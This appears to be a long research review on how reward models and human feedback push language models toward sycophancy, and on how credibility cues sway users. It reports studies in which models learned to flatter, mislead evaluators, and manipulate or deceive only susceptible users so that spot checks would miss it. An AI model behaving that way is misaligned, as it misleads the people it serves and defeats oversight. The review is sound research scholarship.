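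Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistaken view. They added such a view to factual questions and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several ordinary answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, a method known as best-of-N sampling. Sampling more answers made the chosen answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others.

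This is good evidence that the reward determines the direction of the change. It also means training with these reward models should reduce sycophancy on most such prompts. The experiment doesn't show that raters caused the tilt, because the researchers measured finished reward models and not the people whose ratings were used to train them.

### What raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of rated answers from a public Anthropic dataset. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected which answer the rater preferred. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model that Anthropic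 had trained on the same data.

No single feature of a response changed the probability that raters preferred it by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. The data therefore favoured sycophancy, but it was only one fairly weak influence among several on raters' choices.

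Agreeing answers did better when the truth was hard to recognise. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that corrected the user with convincing answers that agreed. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still won 45% of the time. Human raters without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This was a tougher test than everyday rating, because the researchers had prompted a model to be sycophantic and picked the best of 4,096 attempts.

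In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined whether the agreement was deserved. They used an LLM judge to score how far each answer validated the user and whether the user's claim was sound. They applied it to three sets of human ratings: the Anthropic data; votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models; and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

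| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of the agreement with users was appropriate, for example when the user had made a correct factual claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that annotators generally like flattery and models learn it from them.

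The general account is probably right, but the averages hide some large local effects. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The results seem to depend a lot on who the raters are and what they think their job is. Even rewarding agreement with users who are right could cause trouble, because a reward model may learn to favor agreement in general, including with users who are wrong.

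Assertiveness is a clearer case of raters making mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to answer either with authority or with caution and uncertainty. One group of online workers scored the answers' overall quality and another marked specific errors. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The workers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the answer was assertive.

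The workers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Because the instructions changed the answers' length and content as well as their tone, the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of assertiveness.

Assertiveness ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. Hosking and colleagues note that the causation could run either way, since good answers may sound more assured. In a separate experiment, they estimated how much each kind of error lowered an answer's overall score. Refusing to answer had the largest effect, and factual errors had much less. Training a model on such scores therefore encourages it to answer more strongly than it encourages it to be accurate.

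### Separating style from substance in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's rankings come from a regression on visitors' votes, so its operators can add style to the regression and see what changes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, model the probability that A beats B as

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · style difference)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Each β is a model's strength after allowing for style, and γ is how much voters reward the style feature. If γ were 0.25, for instance, a model with a one-unit advantage in style would beat an equally strong opponent 56% of the time.

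The actual regression has four style features, each with its own coefficient γ: length, and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. Li and colleagues divide the difference in length by the combined length of both answers, so 20 extra tokens (words or parts of words) count for much more when both answers are short than when they are long. Length had by far the largest coefficient, and the formatting features had only secondary effects.

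Controlling for style in the 2024 rankings moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B. A follow-up, Arena's *Sentiment Control*, added controls for emojis and emotional tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With the added controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

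These results don't show that style fooled the voters, since a longer answer may contain a useful explanation and a cheerful one may suit the request. Li and colleagues say that their analysis is observational and that length may correlate with quality in ways the regression doesn't capture. If so, controlling for length also removes some real differences in quality. The votes do show that a developer can climb the rankings partly through style, which matters because other people use the same votes as training data.

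### A training experiment that raised false acceptance

Wen and colleagues used Arena votes as one of three training rewards. Their experiment is the best-known attempt to show that ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to real people.

For question answering, they used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. They kept two options per question, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and had a version of Llama-2-7B choose one and argue for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, then had three minutes with the passage to decide which option was right. For programming, a version of Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python solutions to problems from the APPS benchmark. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to evaluate each program and could run it on their own test cases.

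The rewards were meant to imitate ordinary human feedback:

- In one question-answering set-up, a task-specific reward model learned from people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of question.
- In the other, a general reward model learned from about 39,000 Arena comparisons.
- In programming, a solution earned the reward if it passed the two simplest of the benchmark's tests for that problem. A pilot study had found that evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own.

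Evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per dataset without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after RLHF. They approved more of the post-RLHF answers in all three set-ups, but the share of correct answers barely changed.

| Set-up | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
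| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF with the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than they would have by tossing a coin. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs after it (558 seconds, up from 540), so laziness doesn't explain the result. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

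The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. The question-answering model invented evidence before RLHF too, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and it became more plausible after training. In one case the model made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. After RLHF, the generated programs were also harder to read and better at passing simple tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set. The earlier version's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed an evaluator's first test.

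Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Accuracy went up, and false acceptance rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. This control matters because it suggests that the reward was responsible and not reinforcement learning as such. (They also tried to detect the misleading answers from the model's internal activity, and failed.)

### The re-examination

The evidence from question answering is much weaker than it first looked. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on the experiment and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*.

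The most serious problem is that the models saw too little of the stories. The training code cut each story to roughly 480 tokens, and when Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, about 86–88% no longer contained enough information to determine the answer, so the model being trained usually had no way to work it out. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, so they couldn't check whether the answer was right.

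The results showed signs of this problem. On questions with two options, the question-answering model was right about 52% of the time before RLHF and 50% after. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, each trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, around 98% of the time. The model had almost no way to become more accurate, so it could earn more reward only by arguing better.

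They then corrected one of the three set-ups, question answering with the general reward model. They gave both models the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose with the reward to about 70%, from a starting figure of 49% in the main text and 36% in the appendix. They found no sign of the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy stagnated or fell.

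In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model but left the text out again, as in the original experiment. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They write that the missing information entirely explains the original effect. That seems too strong, since the effect disappeared here when other things had changed but the information was still missing, and it is safer to conclude that the original result was fragile.

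Chandna and colleagues' critique is also limited, because they did not repeat the study with human evaluators, retrain models with the task-specific reward, or retrain them on the programming task. They found that the programming experiment cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. But most of the descriptions were complete, and the reward was at least based on running the programs. I would therefore give the programming result more weight than the other two, although nobody has yet shown that it still holds after the corrections.

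Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They call this clearly true in theory and say it has happened in production systems trained on user feedback. But they doubt that this experiment shows how far standard RLHF with paid annotators makes models act on the incentive.

Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate. Real evaluators cannot check every answer against a long article, so the researchers withheld the article from the reward model to imitate weak supervision. They added that truncation is common in popular training software and that not every company can afford to train on long texts. They still regard the result as unintended deception, but accept that people can disagree about what counts as deception.

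The point about weak supervision is reasonable, since nobody can carefully read 5,000 tokens in three minutes. But the human evaluators had the passage and could look up a quotation, while the reward model could not. The reply also does little to justify withholding most of the story from the model that had to answer the question. The original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and mentioned neither limitation. The results still support a narrower finding, that RLHF can produce arguments that mislead real people if the model can't work out the answer and its reward can't detect the truth.

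### Training on users' satisfaction

Users who rate answers to their own questions may want to hear that they are right, whereas paid annotators usually have no stake in the conversations they judge. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that rewards favor sycophancy more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the misconception in it.

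In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. (Micah Carroll also co-wrote the re-examination of Wen and colleagues' experiment.) The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to win approval. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise them and behaved appropriately with everyone else, so a developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation or deception.

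Language models played the users, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would reward such behaviour. But it shows that a model can learn a tactic that fails on almost everyone, as long as the model can identify the users it works on. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed that user feedback poses a risk in practice too.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a simulated shop to test models trained with RLHF for immediate user satisfaction. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean speech produced without regard for whether it is true. In each scenario, a customer sees only the prices and asks an AI assistant about a feature, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. The researchers varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product.

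| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature, before RLHF | Claimed the feature, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The signal detection measures used earlier for readers also work for the assistant's claims. For Llama-3-8B, sensitivity (d′), or how well the claims distinguish products that have the feature from products that lack it, fell from about 2.3 to 1.5. The criterion (c) moved from about 0 to −1.2. So the assistant became far more willing to say yes, and a yes became weaker evidence that the product had the feature.

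To measure indifference to truth, Liang and colleagues define a "Bullshit Index":

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a statement when the researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, y is 1 if the model tells the customer the statement is true and 0 if it tells them the statement is false, and r is the correlation between p and y. An index near 0 means the model's claims closely follow its own estimates, and an index near 1 means they are unrelated. A model that lies consistently also scores near 0, because its claims still depend on its estimates of what is true. After RLHF the index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues infer that the model had become less committed to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them.

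The index can rise just because a model lowers its threshold for saying yes, which is dishonest in a shop assistant but isn't quite indifference to the truth. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 to four statements. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, the index is about 0.01. If it asserts the first three, the index rises to about 0.35, even though those are the three it considers most likely. The fall in sensitivity is better evidence that the claims no longer depended on the facts.

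Liang and colleagues also had an LLM judge label four kinds of misleading language. "Paltering", or using true statements to mislead, rose by 57.8% in the shop, but by only 7.9% on their broader benchmark of 2,400 scenarios and 4.1% on political questions. Its estimated effect on how well users' choices served them also worsened, from −0.49 to −0.89. The labels are unreliable, because human annotators hardly agreed on what counted (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), although the judge matched the majority verdict 70–90% of the time.

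The shop also creates an unusually strong incentive to tell customers what they want to hear. They would most like to hear that a cheap product has the feature they want, and they can't check this before they rate the conversation. Many real situations are like this, but many are not, which may help explain why the increases outside the shop were much smaller.

### What small training runs can show about current models

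The models in these experiments had about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers trained them on one or two narrow tasks with a single reward. Commercial chatbots are much larger and learn from many kinds of feedback, some of which checks correctness directly. Still, small experiments can show that a particular reward caused a change, which surveys of finished chatbots can't do.

These experiments are poor guides to the size of the effect. Replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and making a few smaller changes removed the original pattern from the question-answering experiment. Effects can also be small when the reward is less one-sided. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on scores from an LLM judge, whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage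 points after 1,000 training steps. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

Greater capability could make honesty either more or less rewarding. In the worked example, a better model needs less effort to be correct, which should make honesty more rewarding on tasks it can do. But it also needs less effort for style, and probably for inventing plausible evidence. On tasks that are too hard for the model to do and for its raters to check, it would be in much the same position as Llama 2 with most of the story missing. There will still be such tasks as models improve, though they will be different ones.

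Sharma and colleagues followed Claude 2 through reinforcement learning, which is the closest evidence here to a commercial training run. The model became more likely to tailor its feedback to what the user liked, and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But it was somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed. When the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from a different version of Claude, the answers repeated users' mistakes less often. The same reward model therefore had opposite effects depending on the starting model and the method of optimisation, which is a good reason not to extrapolate from a 7-billion-parameter model to a chatbot released this year.

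## Experiments that change one credibility cue at a time

Training changes many features of a model's answers at once. After RLHF, the answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment contained different arguments, evidence and code, so it is hard to tell which of these persuaded the evaluators. Experiments on single cues avoid this problem by changing only one feature of an answer, ideally for both right and wrong answers.

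Few experiments on AI-written text change one cue, keep the content fixed and use questions with known correct answers. A longer explanation usually makes more claims, and an adviser can't switch from approval to disapproval without changing the advice. Questions about shopping or personal conflicts have no known correct answers, so experiments on them can measure influence but not error.

### Length and explanations

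*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the full design. In its experiments, 301 people in the United States estimated the probability that an AI's answer was right. Each person judged 40 answers, either to exam questions (from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2) or to trivia questions (from GPT-4o). One group of 122 saw the models' ordinary explanations, while the other 179 people saw explanations in nine styles, which combined three lengths with three levels of stated confidence. Each question appeared about equally often in every style.

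GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones had a median of 34. The third version, with about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's level of confidence. People were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in answers with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long. The Bayes factor for the difference between long and short explanations was 25, which means the data were 25 times more likely if there was a difference than if there wasn't.

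The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers, and the evidence favoured no difference by about four to one. Length is the clearest case of a cue that raises belief in both right and wrong answers.

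Long explanations also give more reasons, so this isn't a test of word count alone. But most of these participants could not evaluate the reasons. On the exam questions, they also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the model's answer. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

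Even with ordinary explanations, people's AUC was only about 0.6, while the models' internal probabilities for the same answers had an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. Under the bell-curve assumptions behind sensitivity (d′), AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. This puts d′ at about 0.3 for people and about 1 for the models, so the models' internal probabilities carried much better information about their errors than their explanations conveyed.

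People also overestimated how often the models answered the exam questions correctly, but some of that may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They spread them across the models' confidence levels, which meant including many that were hard for the models, and the models got only 50–55% right. Anyone used to a chatbot that is usually right would overestimate its accuracy on such a sample. The choice of questions can't explain the effect of length, because the same questions appeared in every style.

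In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab tested whether an AI system's verdict influences people more when it comes with an explanation. They had 589 people rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), see feedback from an AI system, and then revise their ratings if they wished. Some people saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false". Others saw the label followed by "because" and an explanation that GPT-3 had written. The label was sometimes wrong, and in those cases the explanation supported the wrong label.

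Wrong AI labels alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these shifts by 0.32 and 0.72 points. Most of the combined effect therefore came from the label, and the explanation increased the label's effect by roughly 40–45%.

The content of the explanation also mattered. Danry and colleagues classed an explanation as logically invalid if it could be true without the label being true. When the AI called a false headline true, people believed the headline 0.35 points less if the explanation was invalid, about as much as explanations had added on average. So people did not accept every sentence with "because" in it, contrary to what popular accounts of the copying-machine study suggest. On true headlines that the AI called false, invalid logic made no detectable difference.

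The paper's title goes further and claims that deceptive explanations change beliefs more often than honest ones. The researchers measured the absolute change in each rating and had not preregistered this comparison. If someone already thinks a true headline is probably true, their rating can rise only a little when an honest explanation confirms it, but can fall a lot when a deceptive one contradicts it. The difference may therefore reflect people's initial beliefs rather than how convincing the explanations were.

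People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not detectably more resistant to deceptive explanations. Those who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation (0.18 points). This may not support Maynard's speculation about sophisticated users, because people rated their own knowledge after judging each headline, and a convincing explanation may have made them feel knowledgeable. The researchers had also ranked and filtered GPT-3's output to find good explanations, so the results apply to a selected set, though GPT-3 is now a very old model.

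### Stated confidence

Steyvers and colleagues varied stated confidence by having the models say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer. Each step up made people more confident in the answer, with Bayes factors above 100 for all three models. People had no other access to the models' confidence. The researchers assigned the wording regardless of whether the model was right, so the same wrong answer became more believable when it began with "I am sure".

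Steyvers and colleagues take this as evidence that people can interpret verbal expressions of uncertainty appropriately. That interpretation is fair if the model's wording reflects how likely it is to be right, which is why hedging is also a possible remedy. But a model can also become more believable just by always sounding sure, as confident advisers did in the weight-guessing experiment when students had no feedback.

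The hedged explanations sometimes changed the substance as well. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. The answer is their velocity, but GPT-3.5, when asked to sound unsure, wrongly argued that the carts might not be moving in the same direction. A reader could lose confidence because of that argument rather than the phrase "not completely sure". The size of the effect of hedging alone is therefore less certain than its direction.

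### Authority

An AI answer can seem more authoritative because of its source label, an expert-sounding persona or citations. The results for these cues are weaker than Hovland and Weiss's results with Oppenheimer and Pravda as sources might suggest.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested the source label as part of a larger project on sycophancy. They gave 801 people AI-written replies to a personal dilemma. They told some people that the reply came from another person and others that it came from an AI. People rated the replies labelled as human as better and more trustworthy, with trust in the adviser higher by 0.56 points for competence and 1.09 points for morals on scales from 0 to 7. But the label had no detectable effect on how justified people felt after reading the reply or how willing they were to make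 amends.

People said they trusted the AI less, but the same words still influenced them about as much, so studies that measure only trust may misjudge the AI's influence. The result also suggests that telling users they are reading AI-written text won't do much to protect them.

A chatbot's persona seems to have little effect on trust, at least in one charity setting. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) compared eight chatbot personas that differed in attitude, authority and reasoning style. Neither authority nor reasoning style affected trust. Across all eight personas, the differences in trust were small and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), though the differences in perceived competence were larger. Expertise may matter less when a chatbot discusses a charitable cause than when it discusses medicine or law.

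Citations are probably the most important authority cue for factual answers, but none of these experiments varied them. A good test would give people the same answer with references that support it, references that don't, or no references. If unsupportive references raised belief as much as supportive ones, people would be responding to the presence of references rather than their content. The test would also need to record who opened the sources, since a reader who checks a reference is no longer relying on the cue.

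### Tone and framing

In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to look for problematic, questionable or unfair chatbot responses. According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the "Charisma Trap" in Human-AI Interaction*, participants had 551 conversations, and their trust in the chatbot rose whether or not they found a problem. The study, which became known for the "charisma trap", is often relevant to discussions of tone, but it did not vary the chatbot's tone.

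The University of Maryland attributes the rise in trust to "trust anchors" such as a professional tone, fast replies and the mere presence of citations. This is plausible, but every participant met these features together, so we can't tell from the study which of them mattered, or whether any did. People told to look for problems may also have expected worse than they found. The study does show that people can notice a chatbot's error without trusting it less, which weakens the idea that users will learn caution from ordinary use.

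Cheng and colleagues varied tone in an experiment with 804 people by rewriting replies with the same content in either a warm, informal style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style had no significant effect on how justified people felt or on their willingness to make amends. After statistical correction, it had only one significant effect on their opinion of the AI. Agreement increased moral trust less when the reply was warm, although the confidence interval for that estimate reached zero. Co-author Cinoo Lee told Fortune (2026) that "it's really about what the AI tells you about your actions".

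Warmth may still matter in other settings. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that warmth has a subtle, indirect influence on reliance, nudging people to accept AI answers when they are very uncertain. Warmth should therefore have less influence on a reader with a clear verdict on a personal dilemma than on someone facing a trivia question they can't answer.

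Framing has a larger reported effect, but the evidence is rough. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or an AI's summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews. The difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%, although the university reports it as "32% more likely".

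The researchers deliberately chose reviews whose framing had changed dramatically, for example from negative to positive. In their wider test, summaries changed the sentiment of the original in 26.5% of cases. If each of those changes increased purchases by 32 points and the other summaries had no effect, the average effect would be about 8.5 points. It would be smaller if typical changes were less extreme.

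The experiment also did not keep the content fixed. A summary is shorter than the review and leaves things out, so a reader who learned nothing about a headset's faults had good reason to want it. That is a failure of the summary, and users have little defence against it if they never see the original, but it is a different problem from a cue that makes people believe the same claim more.

### How often models agree

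Cheng and colleagues studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, views or self-image. This is broader than agreeing with a factual claim. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", it contradicts the user while flattering them.

Their first study tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on 11,587 prompts of three kinds:

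- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human answer from Reddit or a professional columnist;
- 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and the community had decided that they were;
- 6,560 statements describing something potentially harmful, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

The main result is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This figure is a difference in percentage points, but some press accounts report it as an ordinary percentage. The Decoder gives 49 percent, while Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gives 48 percent for the advice questions alone, which is also a difference in percentage points.

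The counts behind the advice figure are in a 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. Among answers that took an explicit position, humans affirmed the user's action 39.1% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 77% to 94% and averaged about 87%, which is 48 percentage points higher than the human rate, or about 120% higher in relative terms. On the Reddit posts, the models affirmed 51% of posters and the human rate was zero by construction, so a percentage increase would be undefined. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) says the 49 covers both sets of prompts, and it is close to the average of 48 and 51.

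The correct reading makes the gap sound bigger, but another choice makes it look smaller. Cheng and colleagues left out every answer that was neutral or affirmed the user only implicitly, because human annotators could not reliably tell those two categories apart. That removed more than two thirds of the answers. The same counts give the following shares when all the answers to the advice questions stay in:

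| Answers to advice questions | Humans | 11 models combined |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly affirm the user's action | 12% | 25% |
| Explicitly decline to affirm it | 19% | 3% |
| Neutral or implicit | 68% | 72% |

On this view, the models affirm people about twice as often as humans do and, more strikingly, almost never object. A human adviser was about six times as likely to tell the user that the action was wrong.

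The same caution applies to the harmful statements. The models endorsed 47% of them on average, again counting only replies that gave an explicit verdict. Across all replies, they explicitly endorsed the action about 10% of the time. GPT-5's rate of 57% is based on the 502 replies, out of more than 6,400, that gave an explicit verdict.

The 51% figure for the Reddit posts is harder to interpret because the models had to reply with only a verdict, and a model that chose verdicts at random would have affirmed half of the posters. Separating leniency from poor judgment would also require the models' verdicts on posts where the community sided with the poster, just as interpreting a false acceptance rate requires the acceptance rate for right answers. The results from the advice questions make leniency more likely, since random errors would not make objections so rare.

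People also disagree about which humans AI sycophancy should be compared with. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes a letter to *Science* in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University argues that highly rated online comments may not capture real social interactions, where humans are often sycophantic too. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues say the right baseline depends on the role people expect an AI to play. They chose third parties with no stake in the conflict, and got similar results with paid online workers.

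Meng has a point, since a close friend would probably be gentler than a popular Reddit comment. But people who want a friend's loyalty know that they are getting it. Someone who mistakes a chatbot's approval for an outside opinion will give it more weight than it deserves, even if friends often say the same thing.

### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had disagreed. Participants read a reply that agreed with either GPT-4o or the community, wrote a message to the other person in the dilemma, and rated how right they felt. These two experiments also varied tone and the source label.

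In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's actions as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or the opposite, and to be polite and empathetic in both cases. The agreeing version affirmed users about as often as commercial models did when given the same conversations.

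The table gives the estimated effect of the agreeing reply compared with the disagreeing one. The two trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dilemma, tone varied | Imagined dilemma, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
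| Trust in competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Would use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Agreement therefore changed people's judgment of themselves more than their opinion of the AI. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they knew much more about what had happened, but a full point on a seven-point scale is still a large change for one conversation. In an exploratory analysis of people's messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who got the disagreeing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the agreeing one.

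None of the experiments had a neutral condition, so the results show that people's attitudes differed after talking to an agreeing AI and a disagreeing AI, but not how much each AI changed them. Much of the difference could come from criticism that made people more apologetic than they would have been on their own. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. A group that talked to no AI would have avoided that problem.

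It is also unclear whether the agreeing AI made people's judgments worse in the live chats. The imagined dilemmas at least came with a verdict from the Reddit community, but for the live chats the researchers deliberately picked conflicts in which reasonable people could side with either party. Some participants who felt more justified after talking to the agreeing AI may have been right, and some who became more willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. It is still worrying that people followed the AI's position, because that position came from its instructions and had nothing to do with the facts of the case.

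In an exploratory analysis, the two versions also differed in how they treated the other person in the conflict. The agreeing AI was less likely to mention that person or to suggest considering their point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the drop in willingness to make amends. If they are right, part of the effect of agreement comes from leaving out information, much as with the product summaries. An AI that took the user's side but described how the other person might feel could be less harmful, and researchers could test this by varying agreement and discussion of the other person separately.

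Participants did not seem to notice that the agreeing AI was one-sided. Stanford University reports that people described the agreeing and disagreeing AIs as objective at the same rate, and concludes that they couldn't tell when an AI was being overly agreeable. The preprint bases this comparison on written reflections, in which 7% of people with the agreeing AI and 8% of those with the disagreeing AI happened to mention objectivity. This is weak evidence about the other 90% or so, who may not have considered whether the AI was objective.

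The published paper also reports that, in the experiment that varied the source label, agreement had larger effects on people who saw the adviser as more objective. But the researchers measured this perception rather than assigning it, so it could be a result of being persuaded as well as a cause. Randomly describing the same AI to participants as neutral or as designed to please would test whether it is a cause.

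### What one paid session leaves out

Most of these participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and they were English speakers in the United States. They had little at stake in their answers. Steyvers and colleagues also told the people who judged trivia answers not to look anything up. That made sense for measuring the cue, but real users who care about an answer may check it, so length or confidence could have a smaller effect on what they finally believe.

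Other features of everyday use that are missing from the experiments could make the effects larger. People outside an experiment choose which AI to use, and participants said they would return to the version that agreed with them. People also decide what to ask and how to describe what happened, although Cheng and colleagues allowed for some of this in the live chats. Someone who consults the same model every week may receive the same approval many times, and repetition makes claims more believable.

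The experimenters measured beliefs and intentions within minutes, so nobody knows how long these effects last. Hovland and Weiss found that the advantage of a trusted source had disappeared after four weeks. The effect of a chatbot's agreement might fade in the same way, but it might not if the person has already decided against apologising and the friendship has ended.

With repeated use, people who ask trivia questions might soon learn which cues to ignore. But people who ask whether they treated a partner badly may never get a clear answer, and an agreeable AI is less likely to bring up the partner's view than any other evidence.

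## Experiments in which people take advice from an AI

Most people in the single-cue experiments read a fixed text and could not argue back. But people usually get advice in conversation, and the adviser may prefer a particular outcome. Several research teams have had chatbots argue for one side in conversations with people, then measured how often people came to agree. Some teams used questions with right answers, so they can show that an AI misled people, while the others can show only that it influenced them.

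### Adding manipulative tactics

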